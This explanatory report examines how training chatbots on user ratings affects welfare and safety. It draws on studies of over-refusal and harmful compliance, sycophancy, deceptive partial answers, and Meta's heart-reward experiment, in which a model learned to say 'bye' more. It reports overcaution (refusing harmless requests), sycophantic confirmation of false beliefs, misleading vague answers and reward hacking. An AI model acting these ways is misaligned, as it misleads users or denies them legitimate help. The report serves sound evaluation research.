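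Suppose users ask whether a herbal remedy they already trust works, and 70% prefer an answer that wrongly confirms it does over one that corrects them. A reward model that always scores the confirmation higher matches users' preferences 70% of the time, the highest possible accuracy on such pairs, while one that always scores the correction higher gets 30%. A company that chose between the models on this measure would reject the one that favors the correct answer. Collecting ten times as many ratings would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of how many users prefer the wrong answer.

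Training can then turn a majority preference into a near-universal habit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With the usual KL penalty, the policy that maximises the training objective satisfies

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap ÷ β),

where the odds are those of writing the confirmation instead of the correction. If the frozen copy of the policy confirms the remedy one time in ten, the old odds are 1 to 9. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 4,800 and the new odds are over 500 to 1. The policy would now mislead nearly everyone, including the 30% who preferred the truth. Real training may stop well short of that optimum, and a larger β would soften the effect, but the direction is the same.

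Meta's heart model comes close to this case. It predicted hearts well, but Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

A reward model with broader training data may be less biased than thumbs ratings towards answers that take over a user's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model's scores to select the best from growing numbers of them. This made little difference to how often the selected answer took over, so the reward model neither favoured such answers, as users who give thumbs ratings apparently do, nor reduced them. The language model that graded the answers was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect in either direction.

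### Satisfaction and welfare

Ratings can also accurately reflect what people enjoy and still be a poor guide to what is good for them. The best-known research on this is a pair of studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). Participants filled in standard questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

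Most people used it little more than the minimum, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes a day. Those who spent more time ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent and compulsive in their use, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person started. A company that treated time spent as a sign of success would have counted them among its most satisfied users.

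This doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk, and someone may turn to a chatbot because they are having a bad month. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't rule this out. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness across all participants could be due to the season. Phang and colleagues report that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. The two organisations' joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes the links with heavy use as correlations and "not causal".

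In the randomised part of the study, Fang and colleagues report that people with either voice did better than people with text when time spent is held constant. But the voices led people to talk longer, about six minutes a day compared with four, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment.

The companion study used automated analysis on more than three million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use. Signs of emotional attachment were rare overall and concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most showed any given sign in under 1% of their conversations, while a few showed it in more than half. These few users would barely change a product-wide average of satisfaction or welfare.

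Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence about cause because they controlled how warm the chatbot was. After a month, people who used the warm versions were no better or worse off in mood, anxiety, loneliness or social contact than people who used the cold ones. Together, the trials give good reason to doubt that a more appealing chatbot makes people's lives better, though the evidence that it makes them worse is weaker.

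The retirement of GPT-4o showed how strongly a few users can feel about a model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 launched, and restored it within days after paying customers protested. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove the model on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until April 3.

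Users protested again. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that thousands of messages about the model poured in during a live podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that some users began building copies of it. The article estimates that about 100,000 people still used the model, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million users a day. That estimate is probably too low, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million users a week.

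Many of the protesters found the newer GPT-5.2 cold, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Their dissatisfaction doesn't show whether the old model was good for them. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated people might benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot, and that others could grieve its loss as they would a friend's. Nobody measured the welfare of either group before and after the change.

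### Why OpenAI counts return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that a shorter visit is often a good sign. On the same day, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to a useful product. It also said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, after an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable.

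A return rate is useful because it can reflect what users learn after a conversation. Someone who followed bad advice on Monday may know by Friday that it was bad. Return is also harder to game in training. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are difficult to predict from individual responses and therefore awkward to use as a reward.

Quick ratings are a weak substitute for measuring whether users come back. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active in their second week. Users whose thumbs-up share was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of staying. Where half of users would otherwise stay, that means about 51% stay. This correlation seems slight for a metric that might decide a release, though the researchers call it strong. People who like a product may both rate it well and stay for reasons unrelated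 to any particular answer.

Return visits are also a biased measure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less over the month while feeling sadder each time a conversation ended. The warm versions caused about one extra case of this for every 23 people and increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. If return rate were the measure, that attachment would be mistaken for usefulness. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in return visits, and says it hopes satisfied users will subscribe long term. It has not published how it measures whether people did what they came for, or how much weight it gives that measure against return visits when the two conflict.

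Measuring satisfaction over a longer period corrects only for harm that users discover and blame on the chatbot. Someone who has adopted a false belief may remain a loyal customer for years, and so may someone who uses the chatbot to deceive others. Long-term satisfaction is therefore a better measure of usefulness than a thumbs-up, but it can't replace a safety test.

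## Safety behaviours, and how users rate refusals

A chatbot's safety behaviours are meant to prevent harm whether or not users like them, so a company has to decide what they are before it looks at any ratings. For a general chatbot, four kinds of behaviour cover most of the ground:

- Refusing harmful requests, such as one for an email that will trick pensioners into handing over their savings.
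- Responding well to a person in crisis. Someone who asks for a painless way to die should get no method, but should get a reply that takes their distress seriously and points them to help.
- Not endorsing delusions or dangerous plans. If a user believes that a newsreader is sending her coded messages, the chatbot should not offer to decode them, even if she would be delighted.
- Not deceiving the user. A chatbot that could not open a file should admit it, although an invented summary might well get a thumbs-up.

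Refusals are by far the easiest of these to study. A refusal usually takes a single reply and has recognisable wording, so researchers can find them in existing conversations and see how people voted on them. A delusion may take fifty messages to develop, and only someone who knows the truth can spot a deception. Most of the evidence on how users rate safety behaviour is therefore about refusals, and it may not apply to the other three kinds.

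### Specifying a refusal

The instruction "refuse harmful requests" is too vague even for human annotators. When OpenAI had annotators rank replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in Kenya. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to specify the desired behaviour in more detail.

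The method starts from a content policy, which lists the kinds of request that count as unsafe, and a behaviour policy, which assigns a type of response to each kind. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for requests about self-harm, acknowledges the person's emotional state but doesn't explain how to do it. The model should comply with all other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful post written by somebody else.

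The researchers then broke these policies into short statements that are either true or false of a response, for example that it apologises, that it criticises the user's morals, or that it answers at least part of the request. A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

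where the helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model, the p's come mostly from the grader's probabilities and the w's are weights. The researchers chose the weights using sets of four responses to the same prompt, ranked by the rules. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above compliance. The fitting procedure penalises every pair in which the better response does not lead by at least one point.

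The team needed human labels for only 518 responses, which it used to tune the grader's instructions. The grader needs to be a capable model, because the largest one judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%. Soft refusals were poor at first but improved when the team trained on about four times as many relevant prompts. A company could therefore have good overall refusal figures and still respond poorly to people in crisis.

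### Two error rates

A refusal test needs a set of harmful prompts, a set of harmless ones and a grader to classify the responses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define an error rate for each set:

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ all harmless prompts

harmful compliance rate = harmful prompts that got an unsafe response ÷ all harmful prompts.

A refusal rate on its own is misleading. If half the prompts in a test are harmful, a perfect model refuses 50% of the prompts, but a model that decides by coin flip also refuses 50% on average. If all the prompts are harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

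Real models can also refuse many requests without being safe. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models. The table gives some of their results on *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that contains harmless prompts that look dangerous and a separate set of toxic prompts.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model that refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
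| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts and still gives unsafe responses to more than one in ten harmful ones. Across all 21 models, which are mostly small and older, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, so neither rate helped predict the other. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) notes that OR-Bench's own comparison of 32 models had found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

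The two findings may be compatible. Developers differ in how well they train models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and one that does this well can score well on both measures. But a developer adjusting a single model often faces a trade-off. When Mu and colleagues changed the training ratio between prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, one error rate fell as the other rose.

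Mu and colleagues' main experiment shows that merging the two rates into one score can rank the safest policy last. Researchers compared three policies without knowing which was which. The policy trained only to be helpful avoided forbidden content in 93.6% of its replies and answered 98.1% of harmless requests. The figures were 100% and 84.7% for the policy trained on human safety labels, and 97.3% and 97.0% for the policy trained with rules. The team combined each pair into an F1 score, a kind of average that is pulled towards the lower number. The policy trained with rules scored highest, at 97.1. The policy trained on human labels was the only one with no unsafe replies, but it scored 91.7, lower than the policy with no safety training.

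An F1 score treats refusing to tell a joke and giving instructions for a crime as equally bad, which few companies would accept. Four-fifths of the prompts were harmless, which probably made the helpful-only policy look safer than it was. On 790 real prompts that an automatic filter had marked as unsafe, that policy produced forbidden content 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-trained policy and 0.2% for the human-labelled one.

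Overall error rates can also hide unequal treatment. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average on the same test. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, declined to produce anything discriminatory. Airavata gave unsafe responses most often to prompts about people with mental disabilities. To find these faults, a company has to score the prompts about each group separately.

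### Partial answers and fallible graders

Many responses are neither a full answer nor a refusal. A chatbot asked how to pick a lock might explain how locks work and suggest calling a locksmith. Benchmarks count such responses differently. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses both FalseReject, which counts a safe partial answer to a harmless prompt as a success, and XSTest, which counts a partial refusal of a harmless prompt as an error. The same cautious reply could therefore improve a model's result on one and worsen it on the other. OR-Bench counts indirect refusals, which avoid the request without openly declining, as refusals.

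RefusalBench, from May 2026, grades responses on a five-step scale: full answer, partial answer, indirect refusal, direct refusal and empty reply. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three, in which the task stays almost the same while the subject becomes more dangerous. The prompts in one set are for proteins that bind to, in order of increasing danger, a human cell receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. Half of the 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help with the most dangerous subjects, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

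Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on the most dangerous ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts, and since a third of them were benign, it must have refused more than 80% of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, though six models refused more often.

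Even that score should be interpreted carefully, because the prompts on the most dangerous subjects still gave a legitimate research purpose, and a model might be right to help. The researchers therefore wrote 15 more prompts that asked for something harmful without such a purpose. Seven models refused these every time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

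All these figures depend on the grader. A simple grader searches for phrases such as "can't help", but it fails on long replies. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) therefore uses a language model to grade any reply that mixes refusal phrases with more than 200 characters of other text. In one example, a chatbot declined to write a tweet mocking people's appearance and offered to write a kinder one. The phrase search marked this reply as partial, while the model grader correctly classified it as a refusal.

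Model graders make mistakes too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a chatbot that was asked in Telugu how to fake a spokesperson's appearance in an advertisement and replied in English with step-by-step instructions. The grader accepted the reply because it ended with a short section on ethics. Al Hasan and Biswas used two graders from different model families, which agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. The harmful compliance rate, which matters more for safety, is therefore the less certain of the two, and a company should have people check a sample of the grader's decisions.

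### The refusal penalty

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) is the most detailed study of how users rate refusals. It uses votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. Pasch started with a public set of 57,477 comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which each model had replied to a single prompt.

Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a small language model on them to find the refusals. This classifier sorts responses by whether the chatbot gives an ethical or a technical reason for holding back, and whether it refuses the task or attempts it with a disclaimer. "I can't help you hack a computer" is an ethical refusal, and "I don't have access to today's gold price" is a technical one. The classifier correctly labelled 88% of the responses held out from its training. Its errors would normally make the categories look more alike, so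 they are unlikely to have produced the large gaps Pasch found.

| Type of response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

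The overall win rate of 8% for ethical refusals includes comparisons in which the other model also refused or hedged. Against a normal response, they won only 4%. The refusal penalty (the drop in user ratings when a model refuses) remained after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, how long their responses were and how closely the responses matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

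The gap between 37 and 21 suggests that users object to more than not getting an answer. Pasch's explanation is that an ethical refusal can sound like a judgement of the person asking, while a technical one only states a limitation. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which examined 3,200 responses, found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds in a way that shifts the blame to the user. However, the two kinds of refusal also follow different requests, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

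Ethical refusals make up only 2.7% of responses, so the 37-point penalty on each lowers a model's overall win rate by about one percentage point. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals were similarly rare in two collections of chat logs, at about 2.5% of replies in one and under 1% in the other. They were no more common among the replies that drew negative feedback, so they did not explain why users complained. One point can still decide a comparison between two closely matched models, and a company that saw only the overall result would not know that the winner had gained it by refusing less.

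Users can also respond to refusals by switching to another chatbot. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this using data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They used a discrete choice model, a statistical method that estimates how much people value each feature of the options from the choices they make. The model covers both whether people make risky requests and which chatbot they prefer, given that it might refuse.

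One study found that proprietary chatbots give better responses and have larger market shares than open-source ones, but refuse more often. This lets weaker open-source models compete for people with risky requests. If every chatbot had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary ones could gain an even larger share. Trying another model is free on a comparison website, so paying subscribers might switch less readily than the study's model implies. A company that tracks satisfaction could see a strict chatbot's average rating improve even as it loses customers, because people with risky requests would take their low ratings with them if they left.

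### Model graders are more forgiving

Language models acting as judges rate ethical refusals much more favourably than users do. In the same Arena comparisons, users gave ethical refusals 16 wins for every 100 losses, while GPT-4o gave them 62 and Llama 3 70B gave them 46. Their ratings were closer for technical refusals, with 35 wins per 100 losses from users, 45 from GPT-4o and 37 from Llama. All three gave normal responses between 105 and 109 wins per 100 losses.

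A company that replaces user votes with a model's judgements will see a smaller refusal penalty. Those judgements aren't necessarily a better measure of safety, because the model may rate cautious language highly even in refusals of harmless requests. To decide whether a particular refusal was right, the company still needs a written policy and a grader that applies it to the request.

Reward models vary even more. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave six of them, including GPT-4o as a judge, several kinds of response to the same requests. Several of the models ranked a flat refusal highest when the stated purpose was malicious. Two ranked full compliance highest on requests that looked harmful, whatever the purpose.

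### Whether users oppose safety

Users may penalise refusals simply because they want harmful content, and some evidence supports this. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at Arena comparisons in which an automatic filter marked only one of the two responses as toxic. Voters preferred the flagged response 51% of the time and the other 28%, with the rest tied. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) also found that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

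Other results suggest that much of the penalty has different causes. It is smaller when the request is clearly sensitive. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's automatic moderation filter. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time and lost 55% on prompts the filter did not flag, compared with 11% and 43% on prompts it flagged. On requests about illegal activity, they won 15% and lost 34%.

This is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, because the other model is also more likely to refuse a plainly illegal request, and voters who see two refusals will often declare a tie. Ties rose to 51% for illegal activity, and Pasch did not adjust these figures for the other model's response. Refusals of prompts flagged as sexual or violent did no better than average, with a win rate of 5%.

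A second explanation is that many refusals are mistakes. The filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that got an ethical refusal, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat at video games. Such filters miss some harmful prompts, so not all of the 70% were over-refusals, but one would expect a high share to be. Suppose 1% of a million requests are harmful, and a chatbot correctly refuses 95% of those and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. It makes 9,500 justified refusals and 19,800 mistaken ones. About two-thirds of the refusals users see are therefore errors, even though both error rates look low. Users are right to rate those refusals poorly.

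Arena voters are also unusual. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January of that year, and that 77% of conversations were in English. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) points out that the data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote. Someone who visits a website to compare chatbots may well be testing their limits. Voters also see a refusal beside another model's answer, whereas ordinary users see only the refusal and may not know that another chatbot would have helped.

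A strong dislike of refusals does not appear in every preference dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed an Anthropic dataset of choices made by paid annotators and found that refusing did little to distinguish the responses they preferred from those they rejected. The annotators had instructions, and the requests were different, so this doesn't establish what ordinary users want.

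### What better wording can change

Wording affects how people respond to a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that, in earlier user studies, people generally preferred refusals that gave reasons and alternatives over bare denials. Pasch found that ethical refusals one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt gained 1.6 points per standard deviation. If the effect of length were entirely causal, one standard deviation of extra length would raise a typical ethical refusal's win rate from 8% to about 17%, still less than half the 36% for normal responses.

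In a controlled experiment on wording, Zheng and colleagues gave 480 people in the United States requests with an innocent or a malicious purpose attached. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or as someone who wanted to offend people. The chatbot refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered something related, gave a vague partial answer or complied in full. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

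The partial answer lowered positive ratings less than half as much as the flat refusal did, and the other two kinds were in between. Giving a reason helped most with ratings for openness. Participants rated full compliance highest, even when their assigned purpose was malicious. But they were only playing a role, and the researchers had screened every reply to make sure it was harmless, so this finding is weak evidence of how people would rate real instructions for a crime.

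Partial answers are popular with users but can mislead them. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as deliberately vague, with no statement that the chatbot is holding anything back, and say that it creates an illusion of compliance. A user could leave believing that a general overview was the best answer available. A company that chose this style for its ratings would make its refusals more popular by weakening another safety behaviour, honesty with the user. The chatbot could instead state what it is leaving out, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that version, so it is unknown how much of the ratings advantage would remain.

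Honest wording would probably remove the part of the ratings penalty that comes from curt, unexplained or judgmental refusals. Removing the part that comes from mistaken refusals requires better judgement about which requests are harmful. Refusing fewer harmless requests would please users without reducing safety, as long as the model did not also comply with more harmful ones.

The remaining dissatisfaction comes from people who were refused something harmful. In the experiment, participants with a malicious purpose reacted worse to correct refusals than participants with an innocent purpose did to mistaken ones. Someone who wants an email to defraud pensioners will be dissatisfied with any reply without one, however courteous. To estimate how much dissatisfaction is of this kind, a company can have reviewers identify the refusals its policy requires, test several honest wordings on similar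 requests, and measure how far the best wording still rates below an ordinary answer. If the company wants to keep those refusals, it has to accept the lower ratings.

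## How training on ratings can weaken safety behaviour

A company may decide to keep certain refusals and put up with the lower ratings they bring. If it also trains the policy on those ratings, it can lose the refusals anyway. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Users' ratings count against some refusals that the company considers correct.
2. The company gives ratings a positive weight in training.
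3. The safety signal that pulls the other way has limited weight, or misses some of the requests that the policy should refuse.

The conclusion is that training makes the policy more willing to comply with harmful requests, but the premises show only that the ratings push it in that direction. A safety signal with limited weight may still outweigh the ratings, so the conclusion depends on the relative strength of the two.

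The second premise holds for at least some companies, since OpenAI has trained on thumbs and Meta on hearts.

### Whether ratings count against correct refusals

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote heavily against refusals, but they are comparing chatbots side by side, which ordinary users rarely do. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) examined what people did after a refusal in ordinary conversations. The method relies on randomness in chatbots' responses, which means the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. If chance decides which request is refused, a difference in what users do next must come from the refusal.

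Kireyev applied this to two public collections of chat logs covering 15 models, using only prompts that a moderation filter scored as at least slightly risky, and measured whether the user sent another message. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. One of those six estimates was an increase of 8 points, with a very wide margin of error, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the request.

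In about half of these cases, a company that rewarded continued conversation would have penalised refusals in training. The size of the penalty would have depended on its particular users. But the study counts all refusals together, including mistaken ones, and many of its models date from 2023. It also assumes that the refused and answered prompts don't differ in any other way, which could be false if a subtle jailbreak phrase affected both the model's reply and the user's persistence.

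*WildReward* gives more direct evidence about correct refusals. The language-model check found roughly 572 complaints about justified refusals among about 186,000 user reactions in the training data, and the researchers corrected those labels. The correction raised the share of harmful prompts on which their smaller reward model preferred the refusal from 28.5% to 90.4% in a standard test.

A third of one percent of the examples thus determined whether the reward model favoured refusing. Correcting this also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts from 97.0% to 72.0%. A policy trained with the corrected reward model might refuse dangerous requests more reliably but also refuse many requests that it should answer.

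The evidence on other safety behaviours is more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people prefer responses that validate what the user has said. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, crowdworkers' choices from an Anthropic dataset, and choices by annotators in five countries from the Community Alignment dataset. A language model judged how far each response validated the user and whether validation was appropriate.

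The overall preference for validating responses was weak. In Arena, the preferred response was more validating in 28% of pairs, less validating in 20%, and equally validating in the rest. The difference was often largest when the user was right, and validating the user is not a problem in those cases. The exception was invalid moral claims and claims about other people, such as a bad justification for mistreating a friend. For these, the gap rose to 23 percentage points in Arena, compared with 3 in the Anthropic data and slightly below zero in Community Alignment.

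Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so of the three groups they are probably the most like users pressing a thumbs button. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may favour the answer that matches their misconception. They did not test this, but if they are right, user ratings are riskier to train on than annotator ratings for questions on which users hold false beliefs.

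### How a difference in score changes the refusal rate

In the herbal-remedy example, training multiplied the odds of a response by exp(score gap ÷ β). The same formula shows how much a dislike of refusals can do once it enters the reward, and a short derivation explains where it comes from. Suppose that the policy can respond to a certain harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. Let p be the probability that it refuses, and p₀ the same probability for the frozen copy from which training started. Let R and C be the total rewards for refusing and complying. With the usual KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise

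pR + (1 − p)C − β × [p log(p ÷ p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p₀))].

The first two terms are the average reward, and the rest is the charge for moving away from the frozen copy. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

R − C = β × [log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − log(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))].

The expression p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of refusing. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

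odds of refusing after training = odds before × exp((R − C) ÷ β).

In an invented example, the reward weights helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and ratings at w. The helpfulness and ratings models each score a refusal 1 point below compliance, and the safety model scores it 3 points above. The difference R − C is therefore −0.7 + 0.9 − w, or 0.2 − w. The policy starts with a refusal rate of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and β is 0.2.

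| Weight on ratings (w) | R − C | Odds multiplied by | Refusal rate after training | Refusal rate if the safety model misses the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 2.72 | 98% | 36% |
| 0.1 | +0.1 | 1.65 | 97% | 26% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.61 | 92% | 11% |

When ratings have a weight of w = 0.1, training still raises the policy's refusal rate, but by less than it would without ratings. The refusal rate falls below its starting value only when w exceeds 0.2. At w = 0.3, it is six percentage points lower than with no weight on ratings, so the policy complies with 8% of these requests instead of about 2%.

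The ratings have this effect because the other two signals nearly cancel out. Helpfulness pulls towards compliance more than twice as hard as ratings do, and safety only just outweighs helpfulness. The company could restore the refusal rate to 98% without giving up the ratings by raising the safety weight from 0.3 to 0.4. This works only where the safety model recognises the danger. If it scores both responses equally, the refusal rate collapses even when ratings have no weight (last column), so a gap in coverage is worse than any of the rating weights in the table.

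Real policies can refuse or comply in many ways, and the responses within each group have different scores. Shapira and colleagues account for this by averaging exp(reward ÷ β) over each group and comparing the averages. (Their β is the reciprocal of the β used here.) Their analysis covers any undesirable behaviour. An exponential average gives very high scores much more weight, even if there are only a few of them. Suppose that, with w at 0.1, one compliant answer in a hundred scored a full point more than the others. The average compliant answer would still score below the average refusal, but the refusal rate would fall to 93% instead of rising to 97%, so a developer who compared only average scores would wrongly predict a rise.

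As with overrated responses, training has little to reinforce if the starting policy almost never complies. With the multiplier of 0.61, a compliance rate of 1 in 10,000 rises to less than 2 in 10,000. The shift is largest on requests where the policy is about as likely to comply as to refuse.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored them all. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several ordinary responses then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Selecting from a larger number strengthened both trends, as the theory predicts.

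They also calculate the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from making a behaviour more common. In the example with w at 0.3, this change is a bonus of 0.1 for refusing, which holds the refusal rate at 95%. The company would need a detector to decide when the bonus applies, and training would then teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

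The best public evidence from a live product comes from the Meta experiment. Han and colleagues chose hearts, although they are rare, partly because they correlated with users returning. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, a slightly stronger link than for thumbs-up. The heart model's correlation of 0.95 with popularity came from ten chatbot versions that the team had not trained on hearts, so it measures how well the model predicts popularity when no chatbot has been optimised against it.

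The heart model also sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a response that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases from its training data with a simple safety classifier. This barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

This looks inconsistent with *WildReward*, where correcting a few hundred labels greatly changed how the reward model scored refusals. One plausible reason is that deleting unpopular refusals still leaves the reward model with hardly any examples of popular ones, whereas relabelling them adds positive examples. The two teams also used different signals and classifiers, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

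Han and colleagues report the following results for their three candidates:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Mistaken refusals on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

Helpfulness fell steadily, by about 4% and then 16%. This is a little surprising, since the team generally found that hearts correlated positively with helpfulness, though negatively with safety. The team attributes the drop to a limit on how far a policy can move from its starting point, so optimizing more for hearts leaves less room for everything else.

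The safety result is less clear. Violations rose by 1.4 points, or about an eighth, when hearts were added to the reward, but did not rise further when their weight was tripled. The policy also made fewer mistaken refusals at the middle weight, which fits a general shift towards compliance. However, mistaken refusals returned almost to their original level at the highest weight, which does not fit that explanation.

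Han and colleagues do not give the number of test prompts. With 1,000 prompts per model, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly three points, and a gap of 1.4 points would need about 4,000 to be statistically significant. Their results are compatible with either a small loss of safety or none.

They also come from a fixed test and do not measure actual harm. If one live prompt in a thousand resembled the test prompts, an extra 1.4 points would mean 14 more violations per million prompts. Their seriousness would depend on whether they were rude jokes or instructions for making a weapon, which a violation rate counts the same.

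The clearest fault Meta found was that the chatbot said "bye" more often, which had little to do with refusals. Messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart. As the weight on hearts rose, the share of the chatbot's messages containing it went from 0.7% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. In one conversation, the version trained most heavily on hearts answered each of several gibberish messages with a goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the version trained without hearts.

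A harmless verbal habit is useful evidence because it is easy to see. Training reinforced behaviour that users rewarded and that neither the helpfulness model nor the safety model penalised enough to prevent. Asking fewer questions could also matter for safety when a user is in distress, since a chatbot that wishes them a wonderful day instead of asking what happened learns less about their situation. A count of safety violations might not reveal that change, and Meta did not report how its versions handled people in crisis.

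Meta's training also differs from the derivation, which adds all the scores for the same request so that the safety score can outweigh the ratings. Meta gave each reward model its own prompts, so the safety model did not score risky requests from the live product. The policy would keep refusing those requests only if what it had learned from the adversarial prompts carried over to them.

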